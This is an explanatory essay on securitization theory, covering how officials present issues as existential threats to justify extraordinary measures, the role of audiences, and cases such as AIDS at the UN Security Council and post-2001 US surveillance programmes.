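# Securitization theory: how officials construct threats that justify extraordinary powers

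## What securitization means and where the idea came from

Securitization theory is an account, from the academic study of international relations, of how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to survival, the people whose agreement matters accept that description, and officials then do things that the ordinary rules would have forbidden. Securitization is the name for the whole process. A group of researchers in Copenhagen, chiefly Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, worked the theory out between the late 1980s and 1998, and other scholars have since applied it to migration, epidemics, climate change and terrorism. (In finance the same word has an unrelated meaning: the bundling of loans or other assets into securities that investors can buy.)

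### The quarrel over what counts as security

For most of the Cold War, specialists in security studied armies and weapons. As late as 1991 Stephen Walt, who wanted to keep that focus, defined the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". By then many of his colleagues wanted a broader definition. Richard Ullman and Jessica Tuchman Mathews each published an article called "Redefining Security". Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg based a definition on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Buzan, in *People, States and Fear*, described military, political, societal, economic and environmental forms of insecurity. Politicians also began to use the term more broadly, as when the American secretary of state James Baker described environmental problems as threats to "the security of our citizens".

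*Broadening the Agenda of Security Studies* (1996) describes the movement as an attempt to "broaden and deepen" the field beyond states and military conflict. The phrase covers two different proposals, which are to include more kinds of danger, such as drought as well as invasion, and to consider the security of people and the planet as well as states.

Wæver, who worked with Buzan at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, largely accepted adding new kinds of danger to the concept of security, but he objected strongly to adding new things to protect. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he argued that if security means meeting every individual's needs, then anything that hurts anyone is a security problem, and the word no longer distinguishes security problems from other harms. He noticed that the wideners often wrote "not only", "also" and "more than", which to him showed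 that they had no concept of security of their own and had borrowed and stretched the military one.

Extending the concept of security to new issues also brought in its older assumptions of an enemy, a defence, and a state in charge of that defence. Wæver's test case was the environment. Most environmental damage is not caused by anyone hostile, so there is nobody to deter. Richard Moss, whom Wæver cites, warned that security language encourages a centralized state response, which suits organized violence but seldom suits pollution. Daniel Deudney feared that it would stir up nationalism. Buzan leaned towards treating environmental questions as economic ones, so that producers and tax officials would have to count the damage, rather than using emergency powers modelled on war. They questioned whether calling the damage a security problem would help, however serious it was.

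Wæver rejected two assumptions that he thought the wideners shared with the traditionalists they were attacking. The first was that security is a fact which exists before anyone talks about it, and the second was that more of it is always better. He asked what someone does by calling a danger a security problem, whereas the others asked which dangers deserve the label. Drawing on the philosophy of language, he argued that calling something a security problem is a speech act, meaning that saying it is itself an action, as making a promise is. An official who does this claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block" the danger.

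Wæver pointed out that security and insecurity are not really opposites. Security means having some response to a security problem, and insecurity means having none. People who have no such problem don't describe themselves as secure, because the subject never comes up. More security is therefore not always better. For many issues the best outcome is desecuritization, Wæver's term for returning an issue from security treatment to normal politics or removing it from the agenda. Baele and Thomson say in *Securitization Theory* that his first paper on the subject, in 1989, gave desecuritization more attention than securitization.

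### The working vocabulary

*Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) first set out the full theory, combining Buzan's list of sectors with Wæver's question about the label "security". An invented example makes the theory's terms easier to follow.

A small republic has had three dry summers. Landowners need permits to pump water from their private wells. The permit office publishes its decisions, farmers who lose their permits can go to court, and the opposition questions the water minister about the permits every week. This is *normal politics*, the handling of an issue through open debate, ordinary law and routine accountability.

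Then the prime minister says on television that the nation will not survive another summer unless the army takes over the wells. She is the *securitizing actor*, the person or body that presents an issue as an existential threat, and her broadcast is the *securitizing move*. The nation is the *referent object*, the thing she says is in danger and deserves protection. The constitution requires a vote of parliament before the army can act inside the country, so parliament is her *audience*, the people whose acceptance she needs. Parliament votes yes, and soldiers seal wells without notice, hearing or appeal. Their actions are *extraordinary measures*, which break or suspend the rules that would otherwise bind officials.

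If parliament had voted no, there would have been a securitizing move but no securitization. According to the 1998 book, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such" (quoted in Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, *'Securitization' revisited*, 2016). Three years earlier, Wæver had written that something is, by definition, a security problem when elites declare it to be so. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because under the earlier one the broadcast alone would have been enough to make the issue a security problem.

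A farmers' union or a hydrological institute could have made the same claim about the wells as the prime minister. Baele and Thomson quote the 1998 list of likely securitizing actors, which includes bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups alongside political leaders and governments. A union or institute would probably have found it harder to succeed, since the speaker's standing is one of the conditions that help a securitizing move work.

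"Normal politics" is the term readers most often misunderstand, because it sounds like praise for liberal democracy. In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, Wæver and Buzan (2020) answer two critics who took it to mean reasoned, civilized dialogue of a European sort. They reply that it means whatever was normal in a given place until somebody introduced an exception. They admit that authors are not the final judges of their own texts, but the 1998 wording supports them. It mentions societies where secrecy or the violation of rights is the rule and officials need no security argument to justify either. If the republic were a dictatorship whose soldiers had always sealed wells at will, the broadcast would have changed very little, and a researcher would have no securitization to study. Whether a measure is extraordinary therefore depends on the rules that bound officials in that place beforehand.

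Some researchers define securitization without requiring that it break rules. Thierry Balzacq's definition, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka present alongside the 1998 one, requires only that the sense of threat lead to a "customised policy". This makes securitization easier to find but harder to distinguish from a government simply taking a problem seriously.

### The scale and the five sectors

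Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place every public issue on a scale with three positions. An issue is *non-politicized* when the state does not deal with it and hardly anyone argues about it. The republic's wells were non-politicized before the dry summers, when people dug them where they liked. An issue is *politicized* once it belongs to public policy and requires government decisions and money, as the wells did when the permit office opened. It is *securitized* once an actor has successfully presented it as an existential threat, and officials handle it outside the established rules. Issues can move along the scale in either direction.

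The second and third positions are easy to confuse because a loud political row can look like an emergency. A parliament that spends a month fighting over the price of new tanks is dealing with a politicized issue, even though the subject is military, whereas the sealing of the wells is securitized without any enemy army being involved. This distinction also answered the traditionalists in the widening debate, who had complained that a field covering everything would have no coherence. Under the book's approach, the field could include any subject, but only when somebody securitizes it.

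Speakers can therefore make the same argument about survival in any of five sectors, which differ mainly in what speakers say is in danger. The referent objects below follow Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an overview of the 1998 book; the claims about the wells are invented.

| Sector | Typical referent object | A claim about the wells |
|---|---|---|
| Military | The state and its territory | A neighbour is diverting the river to weaken the country before an attack |
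| Political | Sovereignty, the form of government, the ruling ideology | Foreign companies own so many wells that the government no longer governs |
| Economic | The whole economy, or one industry | Farming will collapse and take the banks with it |
| Societal | A collective identity, such as a nation or a religious community | The villages that keep the old way of life alive will empty |
| Environmental | The climate, an ecosystem, a species | The wetlands will dry out and never recover |

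The choice of sector affects the response. If officials present a drought as a danger from a hostile neighbour, the obvious answer is troops on the border, but if they present the same drought as the loss of farming, the answer may be to seize private property.

The societal sector is the least familiar of the five, and much of the later argument about migration depends on it. In *The Societal Sector*, Dandrifosse summarizes the relevant chapter as concerning communities that define themselves by a shared identity and come to feel that it is under threat. Wæver had compared societies with states in 1995, arguing that a society fears it can no longer live as itself if it loses its identity, much as a state does not survive as a state if it loses its sovereignty. But a state has officials who may speak for it, while nobody has a settled right to speak for a society. Anyone can claim that the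 nation's identity is dying, and Wæver thought one can see how much backing the speaker had only afterwards. He also warned that careless use of "societal security" might lend respectability to people who wanted to define immigrants and refugees as a danger.

This is in some tension with his complaint against the wideners. The chapter says that the concept of security refers to the state, but it also accepts society as a second thing to be secured, and by 1998 the list included local species. Unlike Galtung and Øberg's list, it did not grow to include everything, because someone had to claim that a thing's survival was at stake and get that claim accepted.

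### Whether the danger is real

The theory does not imply that threats are imaginary. The republic's reservoirs really are low, and a researcher studying the case can accept the hydrologists' findings. The researcher wants to know why officials responded to the drought with soldiers rather than water meters and higher prices, who gained power as a result, and whose objections stopped counting. Wæver held that calling a problem a security issue never simply reflects the nature of the problem, but is "also a political choice". He did not think that words alone determine security, observing that a country invaded by a foreign army needs the military strength to resist it.

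Governments sometimes treat a small or nonexistent danger as a security matter but not a larger one. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism with road accidents. Accidents kill many more people each year, yet most societies tolerate them, while governments have used terrorism since September 2001 to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open with the example of George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, although the weapons did not exist.

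Mainstream security scholars have complained that securitization theory takes threats to national security too lightly. The complaint has some merit, because the theory cannot measure danger. It therefore cannot establish whether the prime minister was right about the coming summer, which may be what a citizen of the republic most needs to know. Wæver and Buzan accept this limit. They prefer desecuritization in the abstract because every securitization has drawbacks: officials argue from necessity, fewer choices remain open, and a small elite gains power. But they say the theory cannot determine in advance whether the urgency of a particular case justifies those drawbacks. Some writers on climate change want governments to securitize the problem deliberately, because they see no other way to mobilize enough resources in time.

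### Copenhagen and Paris

The ideas described so far come from the Copenhagen School, the group around Wæver and Buzan. The Paris School is the group around Didier Bigo, whom *European Non-Traditional Security Theory* (Floyd and Croft, 2011) pairs with Jef Huysmans. Copenhagen researchers look for a declared exception, the moment when someone announces a threat to survival and asks for release from the rules (an idea found earlier in the work of the German jurist Carl Schmitt). Paris researchers study the daily routine of police, border and intelligence services, where an issue can become a security matter without any announcement. In the republic, a Copenhagen researcher would study the broadcast and the vote, while a Paris researcher might start years earlier, in the permit office, on the day a clerk began sending the list of well owners to the police. The labels are loose, and Balzacq,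 Léonard and Ruzicka advise caution with them. Their example is Lene Hansen, who works at the University of Copenhagen but has written one of the stronger criticisms of the Copenhagen approach. She argues that a theory that begins with someone speaking about a threat will miss the women for whom speaking up is itself dangerous.

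## How declaring an existential threat is meant to change the rules

In the 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe the plot of a securitizing move as having three parts: an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. In her broadcast about the wells, the prime minister presented the nation's survival as under threat, the coming summer as the point of no return and the army as the way out. The theory tries to explain how making such a claim could give her powers she did not normally have.

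A threat to survival changes the usual ranking of issues. Wæver wrote in 1995 that a security problem is one that can "alter the premises for all other questions". Schools and pensions normally compete with the wells for money and attention, but if the state may not exist next year, there may be no school budget to argue about, so the wells come first. The point of no return rules out waiting. Without a deadline, parliament could agree that survival is important and still delay by sending the matter to a committee. The way out ties the fear to one remedy. This is often the easiest part to attack, because a member of parliament can accept every claim about the reservoirs and still prefer water meters to soldiers.

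Wæver used the logic of war to explain how a declared danger leads to broken rules. He drew on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who argued that the decision to fight is political but that fighting follows its own logic. Each side has reason to use all its strength, and a state that holds back for political reasons fights worse and may lose its political aim as well. Someone who describes a drought as a matter of survival applies that reasoning to wells. Hearings and notice periods that protected farmers last year now look like delays that could destroy the country. The law on wells may not have changed, but the people who would ordinarily enforce it let violations pass.

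### In saying and by saying

The idea that words can act in this way comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. He noticed that saying "I promise to pay you back" makes a promise rather than describing one, so the sentence is neither true nor false. It either works or misfires, depending on what he called felicity conditions, such as whether the right person says the right words in the right setting.

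Austin also distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something from what the speaker does *by* saying it. If a man shouts "watch out" to a cyclist, in saying it he warns her, which is an illocutionary act. By saying it he may make her brake or frighten her into a ditch, which are perlocutionary effects. He has warned her even if she rides on, as long as she heard him and understood the words as a warning. Austin called this hearing and understanding "uptake."

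The distinction determines what evidence a researcher needs. If securitization is an illocutionary act that requires only uptake, the prime minister has succeeded once viewers understand her, and a transcript of the broadcast is nearly all the evidence needed. If it is a perlocutionary effect, she has succeeded only if the broadcast changed minds or votes, and the researcher has to show that it did.

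Wæver chose the illocutionary reading but asked for more than simple uptake. The audience must agree with a securitizing move, not just hear and understand it. *Can the subaltern securitize?* (Bertrand, 2018) explains that Wæver follows the philosopher Marina Sbisà, who thinks that an audience helps to make the act. Wæver's own examples of speech acts were betting, promising and naming a ship, and betting shows why agreement matters. However clearly a man says "I bet you ten pounds", there is no bet until somebody accepts. The acceptance is part of the bet, whereas any surprise at the offer is only an effect of it. Naming a ship requires only an authorized person and the proper ceremony, without anyone's acceptance.

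### From declaration to acceptance

In 1995 Wæver defined security so that an elite's declaration was enough to make something a security matter, much as a ship gets its name when the right person announces it. The definition makes sense for the governments he had in mind, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe during the Cold War, which treated most kinds of contact with the West as possible threats to their rule. They could define a challenge as a security matter whenever they chose, and they had the police, and as a last resort allied tanks, to back this up. Wæver wrote that pressing such an elite for change was like playing against someone who can alter the rules at any time.

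By 1998, the theory required an audience to accept the claim of a threat, so a declaration could fail. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) describes a shift in emphasis from speech that produces security to speech as one component of something that speaker and audience construct together, though it allows that this may simply be a tension within the theory. The later version suits parliaments better and gives opponents a part to play, but the 1998 book leaves it unclear whose acceptance counts and how anyone would recognize it.

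The two definitions differ less than they seem to, because Wæver allowed for failure from the start. He wrote in 1989 that the most interesting thing about a speech act may be that it can fail. He thought that a government that invokes security risks some of its general authority to block one particular challenge. A prime minister who proposes stricter permits and loses the vote has lost a bill, but if she says that the nation will die without the army and loses, parliament has in effect told her that it does not trust her judgement about the nation's survival, and her next warning will count for less. The Eastern European regimes lost their authority in 1989, when their appeals to security stopped working.

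This helps explain why governments don't present every problem as a matter of survival. It may also give an audience some reason to listen, since the speaker has something to lose. But the argument applies best to governments. A farmers' union that makes the same claim about the wells has no sovereignty to risk, and if nobody believes it, it can repeat the claim the next year.

### What makes acceptance more likely

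The 1998 book lists three facilitating conditions, which Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, traces to Austin's felicity conditions. First, the claim should follow the grammar of security, a plot with a threat, a deadline and a way out. Second, the speaker should hold a position of authority in relation to the audience. Third, the alleged threat should involve things people already fear, such as tanks or polluted water, because they then accept the danger more readily. A prime minister with enough authority may still struggle to convince city voters who have never feared a dry well. The conditions make success more likely but do not guarantee it.

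Stritzel finds the condition about the threat itself puzzling. Read literally, it implies that material facts help to cause securitization whatever anyone says about them, which is odd in a theory about the power of language. Wæver saw the problem and called this part of the theory "highly sensitive" because it could bring objective threats back in. He later explained that he meant features that people have historically associated with danger. Tanks, for example, would matter because of what the audience remembers about them. This is a reasonable revision, but a researcher must then know a good deal about the audience's history before she can say whether the condition holds.

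### AIDS at the Security Council

The elements of securitization can be untidy in practice. On 10 January 2000, the American vice president, Al Gore, chaired the United Nations Security Council's first meeting of the new century. In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Vice President Al Gore*, Gore (2000) invited its members to explore "a brand new definition of world security". He pointed out that in more than 4,000 meetings, the Council had never discussed a health issue as a security threat.

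Gore was the leading securitizing actor. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, supported him by telling the meeting that AIDS was no less destructive in Africa than war, according to the United Nations' press release *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000), which lists more than forty speakers over seven hours. Both men easily met the condition of authority. Presenting AIDS as a security threat was harder, because a virus has no intentions and the disease kills slowly. Gore therefore described it as an enemy, calling it "a global aggressor that must be defeated", as CBS News reported in *Gore Pledges Africa AIDS Aid* (2000).

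The referent object, the thing said to be under threat, varied between speeches. Annan spoke of African health services, teachers and orphans, while Gore began his main speech with a quotation about young people who would not reach adulthood and an economy that would shrink. Those are threats to societies, but the Council's business is international peace, so the speakers also had to connect the disease with stability between and within states. The point of no return was even vaguer. The speakers warned about what would happen if the epidemic kept spreading, but nobody could say when it would be too late to act.

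Gore also needed to persuade two audiences: the Council's members, to accept that AIDS belonged on their agenda, and the American Congress, to approve the $150 million the White House was requesting for vaccine research and prevention in Africa. In a United Nations (2000) meeting record from later that year, a delegate, evidently speaking for the United States, also puts pressure on the Council by saying that his delegation will not vote for future peacekeeping resolutions that leave out AIDS. A vote obtained partly through such pressure shows some kind of acceptance, but it is weak evidence that the other members had come to see the disease as a threat to survival.

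In Resolution 1308, adopted on 17 July, the UN Security Council (2000) stated that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This is milder than Gore's description of an aggressor, and it falls well short of declaring an existential threat. The remedy was also mild. The resolution's subtitle in the UN catalogue refers to training peacekeepers in HIV prevention, which no rule had forbidden. The Council's most extraordinary act may have been to discuss a disease at all, which broke with half a century of its own custom. Under the strict definition, the Council accepted a diluted claim and authorized hardly anything exceptional, but the case meets Balzacq's looser definition, which requires only a customized policy.

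Scholars disagree about how much the securitization of AIDS achieved. McInnes and Rushton (2013), in *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory*, show that its success was open to challenge. A security claim depends on shared belief, but speakers support it with statements about the world, so disputes over the evidence can undermine it.

Feldbaume (2009), in *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, gives the security link more credit. From 27 interviews and a review of the literature covering 1985 to 2007, he concludes that it played a major and under-recognized part in efforts against the pandemic. The two findings are compatible, because a security argument can help raise money for some years while people dispute its factual basis. It is harder to say how much of the attention was due to security language, because campaigners were also using development and human rights arguments in the same decade.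 Rushton, who examined four major international statements on the disease in *Framing AIDS*, treats those arguments as rival ways of winning priority for it.

A security argument may do harm even when it works. Stefan Elbe argued in 2006 that calling AIDS a security threat can bring political attention and money that a health ministry would struggle to get. But it also encourages governments to favor the people who matter most for security, probably soldiers and officials, who may then receive treatment before everyone else. Help for foreigners comes to depend on the donor's national interest. People with HIV may lose civil liberties, and describing their illness as an overwhelming threat undoes years of work to get others to treat them normally. Elbe thought securitization theory could not settle whether the gains justify these dangers, but he hoped that people who knew about the dangers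 could reduce them.

One way to limit the harm is to reserve security language for rare cases. Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, consider a strict standard that only rapidly spreading pathogens would meet, because emergency disease control can mean suspending ordinary rights. AIDS would probably not qualify, despite killing far more people than many faster outbreaks. The standard makes sense if the security label is meant to justify quarantine, where speed matters most. But Gore mostly wanted money and attention, and how fast a disease spreads is a poor test of whether it needs them.

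### Whether the force lies in the words

Stritzel's main objection is that the theory explains the force of a security claim in two different ways. In what he calls the internalist reading, the force comes from the utterance, which can create a new situation and even give the speaker her authority. In the externalist reading, it comes from the speaker's existing position and from ideas already in circulation. He shows that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde use both readings on a single page, describing securitization as a process of building a shared understanding and also as "the utterance itself".

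He prefers the externalist reading and illustrates it with organized crime in the United States. When politicians presented the mafia as a national threat, between the early 1950s and the late 1960s, Americans had already learned from films to recognize the gangster's suit and accent. The main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, long worked in the background, influencing the flow of information, while the FBI was the more visible and respected voice. A researcher looking only for a dramatic declaration by a famous official would miss much of this.

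Internalists answer that some speech acts succeed without much support from their context. Wæver and his co-authors write that a speech act can "establish meaning that is not already in the context". The AIDS debate partly supports each side. Gore's place in the chair and the American threat to withhold votes are just what Stritzel would look for. Yet nothing in the Council's earlier practice had made it an authority on disease, and it gained some of that authority by holding the debate. Stritzel's framework allows for this, since he accepts that a threat claim can change its context. He is right that the 1998 text is inconsistent, but a researcher can handle this by reporting both what the speaker started with and what she gained by speaking.

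McDonald argues that the theory is too narrow. It focuses on speech, but images, such as those of the burning World Trade Center, and the routines of border officials also shape what people fear. It also treats security only as a response to threats. When Amnesty International titled a publication on Turkey *No Security Without Human Rights*, it used "security" to mean something worth having, a use the theory barely covers.

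In McDonald's strongest example, the Australian government sent its navy in August 2001 to block the *Tampa*, a cargo ship carrying more than 400 rescued asylum-seekers, and described asylum-seekers as an immediate threat. By then, Australian politicians had been campaigning against immigration since the mid-1990s, and the government was already holding asylum-seekers in detention centres. McDonald thinks a study of only the two months that look like textbook securitization would miss most of how asylum-seekers came to be seen as a threat.

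A defender of the theory can concede the history and still think the two months matter, because the naval blockade and the rejection of parts of refugee law were new. Images are harder to add to the theory than McDonald's criticism might suggest, as he acknowledges. A photograph can mean different things to different viewers, and the newspaper that prints it may not be asking for any emergency measure. The theory is narrow partly because its founders wanted to identify a particular kind of event. That is a fair reason for a narrow definition, but it does not justify calling everything that makes people feel threatened securitization.

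### People who cannot speak about their insecurity

Some people never make a securitizing move. Lene Hansen raised this "silence problem" in 2000, using honour killings in Pakistan as her main case. A woman who reports that her family may kill her can put herself in more danger by doing so. Hansen argued that if security is a speech act, it is also "deeply implicated in the production of silence".

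Bertrand extends the argument to people whom colonial and other hierarchies have pushed to the margins, and distinguishes several ways they fail to securitize. One of the republic's seasonal labourers, for example, drinks contaminated water but says nothing because he would lose his job if he complained. Another petitions parliament, whose members understand his claim but reject it. A third writes that his village is dying, and the clerk files the letter as a wage dispute because nobody in the office thinks of labourers as people who make claims about security. Bertrand adds that well-meaning outsiders who speak for such people do not solve the problem, since the labourers still have no say in how others describe their danger. She also thinks that securitization theory's reputation as a critical theory has helped hide the theory's own part in this.

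The usual reply is that the theory describes an injustice without approving of it. Nicole Jackson, whom Bertrand quotes, found that women in Central Asia had almost no voice on the trafficking of women for prostitution, while terrorism and drugs received most of the attention. She wrote that this "does seem to be the reality even if it is to be condemned". Wæver's preference for desecuritization suggests another reply, that a security label might not help the women because it would hand their problem to the state, whose police or soldiers may be part of what they fear.

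These replies deal better with the moral charge than with the practical one. A researcher who collects securitizing moves has no record of the moves that fear prevented, so she cannot tell an issue that worries nobody from one that nobody dares to raise. The two problems can occur together, as with AIDS. When a vice president calls the disease an aggressor, a woman hiding her infection from her family has one more reason to keep quiet. A researcher would not find her by studying Security Council speeches and would have to look in clinics and interviews.

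## Who has to accept the claim, and how acceptance can be recognised

In the invented republic, the constitution made parliament the audience, but in real cases the audience is seldom so clear. When a president warns of a threat on television, voters, ministers, judges, generals and allied governments may all be listening. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde give little guidance on which of these listeners count or what they must accept.

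Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde define the audience in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) as the people whom the securitizing act tries to convince. Murphy (2020), in *The securitization audience in theologico-political perspective*, points out that under this definition, a speaker who selects the audience could choose the listeners most likely to agree. For their chapter in *Securitization Theory*, a 2011 collection edited by Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert searched the 1998 book for guidance and found examples of securitizing actors but none of audiences. In that book, the audience decides on one page whether securitization has succeeded, but three pages later the actor decides whether to handle something as an existential threat.

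The 1998 account of acceptance is also unclear. Acceptance need not come from free discussion, but the claim must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, even if no one adopts them. A researcher would therefore have to judge which emergency measures the audience would have tolerated from the government. Wæver acknowledged in 2003 that the concept of the audience needed a better definition.

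A change in policy does not by itself show that an audience accepted the claim. Nicole Jackson, whose work on Central Asia Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss in *'Securitization' revisited*, proposed using such a change as an indicator of securitization. But suppose that soldiers seal the republic's wells. If a researcher infers from this that parliament accepted the prime minister's claim, and then explains the sealing by parliament's acceptance, the argument is circular, because the sealing is the only evidence of that acceptance. The indicator would also be misleading when an audience believed in the threat but refused the remedy, or when a government acted without convincing anyone.

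To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need evidence of acceptance other than the measure itself, such as debates, opinion polls, the minutes of meetings, or the reasons members gave for their votes. A vote alone is weak evidence of belief, because members may vote yes out of party loyalty or because someone has threatened them with consequences elsewhere, as the American delegate did over AIDS and peacekeeping.

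### The audience with the power to authorize

Balzacq made the audience central in a 2005 article. He treated securitization as a sustained effort to persuade particular people, whose fears and existing knowledge determine which arguments will work. His chapter in the 2011 collection illustrates this with Demosthenes, who asked the Athenians to vote for fifty warships against Philip of Macedon. Demosthenes spoke of "we" and "us", recalled the Athenian victory over Sparta, and named cities that had once been friendly. A researcher can study how well such a speech fits its listeners without knowing how they voted, which avoids the circular argument, but a speech that fits its listeners well can still fail.

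Balzacq proposed the concept of an "empowering audience" (also called the enabling audience in later work) to identify whose agreement matters. This audience must have a direct connection with the issue and be able to authorize the measures that the securitizing actor wants. In the republic, that means parliament rather than the television viewers. The concept considerably narrows the range of possible audiences, but it identifies an audience by its power and so does not establish whether that audience was convinced.

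Balzacq distinguishes formal support, such as a vote in a legislature, from moral support, such as the agreement of the public. He writes that moral support is generally necessary and formal support generally sufficient. The two claims cannot both be true of the same case, because if a vote is enough on its own, the government does not need the public's agreement.

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, divides securitization into two stages. In the first, identification, the public can give moral support to the claim that an issue is a security matter. In the second, mobilization, parliament can give formal support to extraordinary measures. Prime Minister Tony Blair took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003 with Parliament's consent but without the public's moral support. Roe considers the formal support more crucial.

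Whether this was a successful securitization depends on whose acceptance the researcher requires. Roe's division is useful because it keeps both results instead of forcing them into one verdict. It is less convincing when it assigns one question to each audience, because both audiences faced both questions and their answers could differ. A voter who opposed the invasion might still have believed that Saddam Hussein had dangerous weapons and preferred to leave the matter to inspectors. A member of Parliament had to judge the danger as well as decide whether to support the war.

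Under the royal prerogative, a British government can go to war without Parliament's approval, so no law obliged Blair to ask the House of Commons. Its consent mattered because he had chosen to seek it and could hardly have carried on as before if he had lost the vote.

In *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, Wertman and Kaunert (2022) distinguish a *legal audience*, a body whose approval the state's rules require, from a *political audience*, whose approval the securitizing actor or another audience considers essential even though the rules do not require it. They cite the Commons vote on Iraq as formal support, but by their own definitions the Commons was a political audience.

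Their best examples come from Israel. In May 1967, after Egypt moved its army east of the Suez Canal and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, the Israeli military asked the government to authorize a pre-emptive attack. The government, as the legal audience, agreed that the threat was existential but refused to act without American support, which made Washington a political audience. In 1981 Menachem Begin ordered the bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor without first telling the American administration. When Ehud Olmert faced a similar decision about a Syrian reactor in 2007, the absence of an American objection seems to have influenced him. The measure was much the same, but the two prime ministers had different ideas about whose approval they needed.

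Anyone can identify the legal audience in advance by reading the constitution, in monarchies and dictatorships as well as in democracies. But there is no legal audience when the ruler who makes the claim also has sole power to act on it. The political audience is harder to establish because it depends on what leaders believed. The evidence often comes from memoirs, whose writers may like to say that others shared in the decision. Wertman and Kaunert also count a lack of objection as support, so an ally that keeps quiet for its own reasons appears to have accepted the claim.

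### The same claim before different audiences

Mark Salter focused on where people hear a claim. He borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre in which people perform differently on stage and behind the scenes. Salter distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings. Each has its own rules about who may speak and what counts as a good argument, so engineers may accept a claim that newspaper readers reject.

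Salter also breaks acceptance into four questions. Do people treat the issue as a proper matter for politics? Do they accept that the threat is existential? Do they accept the proposed solution? Does the securitizing actor receive new or emergency powers? A researcher can answer the second and third from what people say, without inferring belief from the grant of powers. Salter still counts a securitization as successful only if policy, discourse or budgets change, because he finds "resonance" too unstable to measure. This avoids circularity as long as the change is part of the definition of success and isn't also used as proof that the audience was persuaded.

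He applied the scheme to American counter-terrorism programmes after the attacks of September 2001. The best known is Total Information Awareness, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding in January 2002. Its director was John Poindexter, a former official notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. The plan was to combine government databases with commercial records, including card purchases, prescriptions and travel bookings, and to search them for signs of terrorism. Officials at DARPA supported it, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved it despite the reservations of scientists and civil libertarians on a review committee. (Wertman and Kaunert, retelling the case, list the committee among the supporters, which suggests how easily acceptance can be misread.)

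Library, privacy and libertarian groups then campaigned against the programme, and in July 2003 the Senate halted its funding. In Salter's reading, the opponents accepted that terrorism was an existential threat but rejected the powers that officials said were needed. He concludes that the securitizing move succeeded in the technocratic setting and failed in the popular one.

Later events make "failure" too strong a word for the outcome. Congress closed the programme's office in the autumn of 2003, but a classified annex to the same law allowed some of its tools to be used in foreign intelligence work. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved, under new names, to a research group serving the National Security Agency. Parts of the work had continued in a setting where far fewer people had to agree, which Salter's idea of settings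 explains well.

His second case is the Policy Analysis Market, a 2003 Pentagon proposal under which experts would have traded predictions about economic growth, political stability and military activity in eight countries. To win funding, its designers used dramatic examples, such as the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the fall of the Jordanian monarchy. The same examples horrified the public, and the Pentagon cancelled the project within a day of the news coming out. The case shows clearly that an argument can work in one setting and ruin a proposal in another. It is weaker evidence about securitization, since a prediction market suspends nobody's rights and looks more like an unusual research tool than an emergency power.

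Even with four questions and four settings, acceptance can be hard to judge. One example is the REAL ID Act, which set national standards for the driving licences that American states issue. Salter first classes it as a failure because state governments and the public did not accept identity fraud as an existential threat. Later in the same chapter, he lists it among the successful securitizations and says it met little public resistance. Each verdict has some support, since Congress had passed the law but many states were resisting it. Salter does not specify which setting is decisive, so a researcher has to choose one in advance.

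Léonard and Kaunert tried to connect the separate audiences using John Kingdon's 1984 account of how governments change policy. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, decision-makers come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and judge whether they are workable. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and bargaining over votes. A policy window opens when the streams come together, and a securitizing actor with a proposal ready can then push it through. Each stream has its own audience, which responds to different arguments.

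Léonard and Kaunert illustrate this with a British plan of 2003 to process asylum claims in centres outside the European Union. The government had just published a record figure of 85,865 asylum applications for 2002, and politicians from both main parties were describing asylum-seekers as a security problem. Early drafts of the plan referred to terrorists using the asylum system, and even to military action in the refugees' countries of origin as a last resort. Blair sent the other European governments a version without those passages, based mainly on arguments about cost and efficiency. Germany and Sweden objected, newspapers wrote about "camps", and Britain withdrew the plan in June. They conclude that the government had persuaded its audiences in the problem and policy streams but not in the politics stream.

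The case shows how a government adapts its argument to its listeners, but it is an odd example of a failed securitizing move. Blair had removed most of the security argument by the time the other governments saw the plan, so they could hardly have rejected that argument. The difficulty with votes also arises again in the politics stream. In Kingdon's account, politicians in that stream build coalitions by granting concessions, and a government that joins in return for a favour may not believe in the threat.

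Wertman and Kaunert complain that a researcher using Salter's settings or Kingdon's streams could keep adding audiences indefinitely and still not know why one refusal stops a measure and another does not. In *Collective securitisation in the EU*, Floyd (2018) describes James Sperling and Mark Webber's simpler rule for international bodies, in which the organization is the securitizing actor and its member states are the audience. That rule identifies the audience for a proposal from NATO or the EU as a whole, but not for the asylum plan, in which one member state was trying to persuade the others.

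### Whether success requires an audience at all

Most of these repairs assume that audiences can do more than assent. Côté (2016) examined that assumption in *Agents without agency*, a synthesis of 32 empirical studies of securitization, asking who the audience was in each study and how it took part in constructing security. The case studies described active audiences, whereas the theoretical writing treated audiences as "agents without agency" who only receive a message. He argues that the theory should also treat audiences as active.

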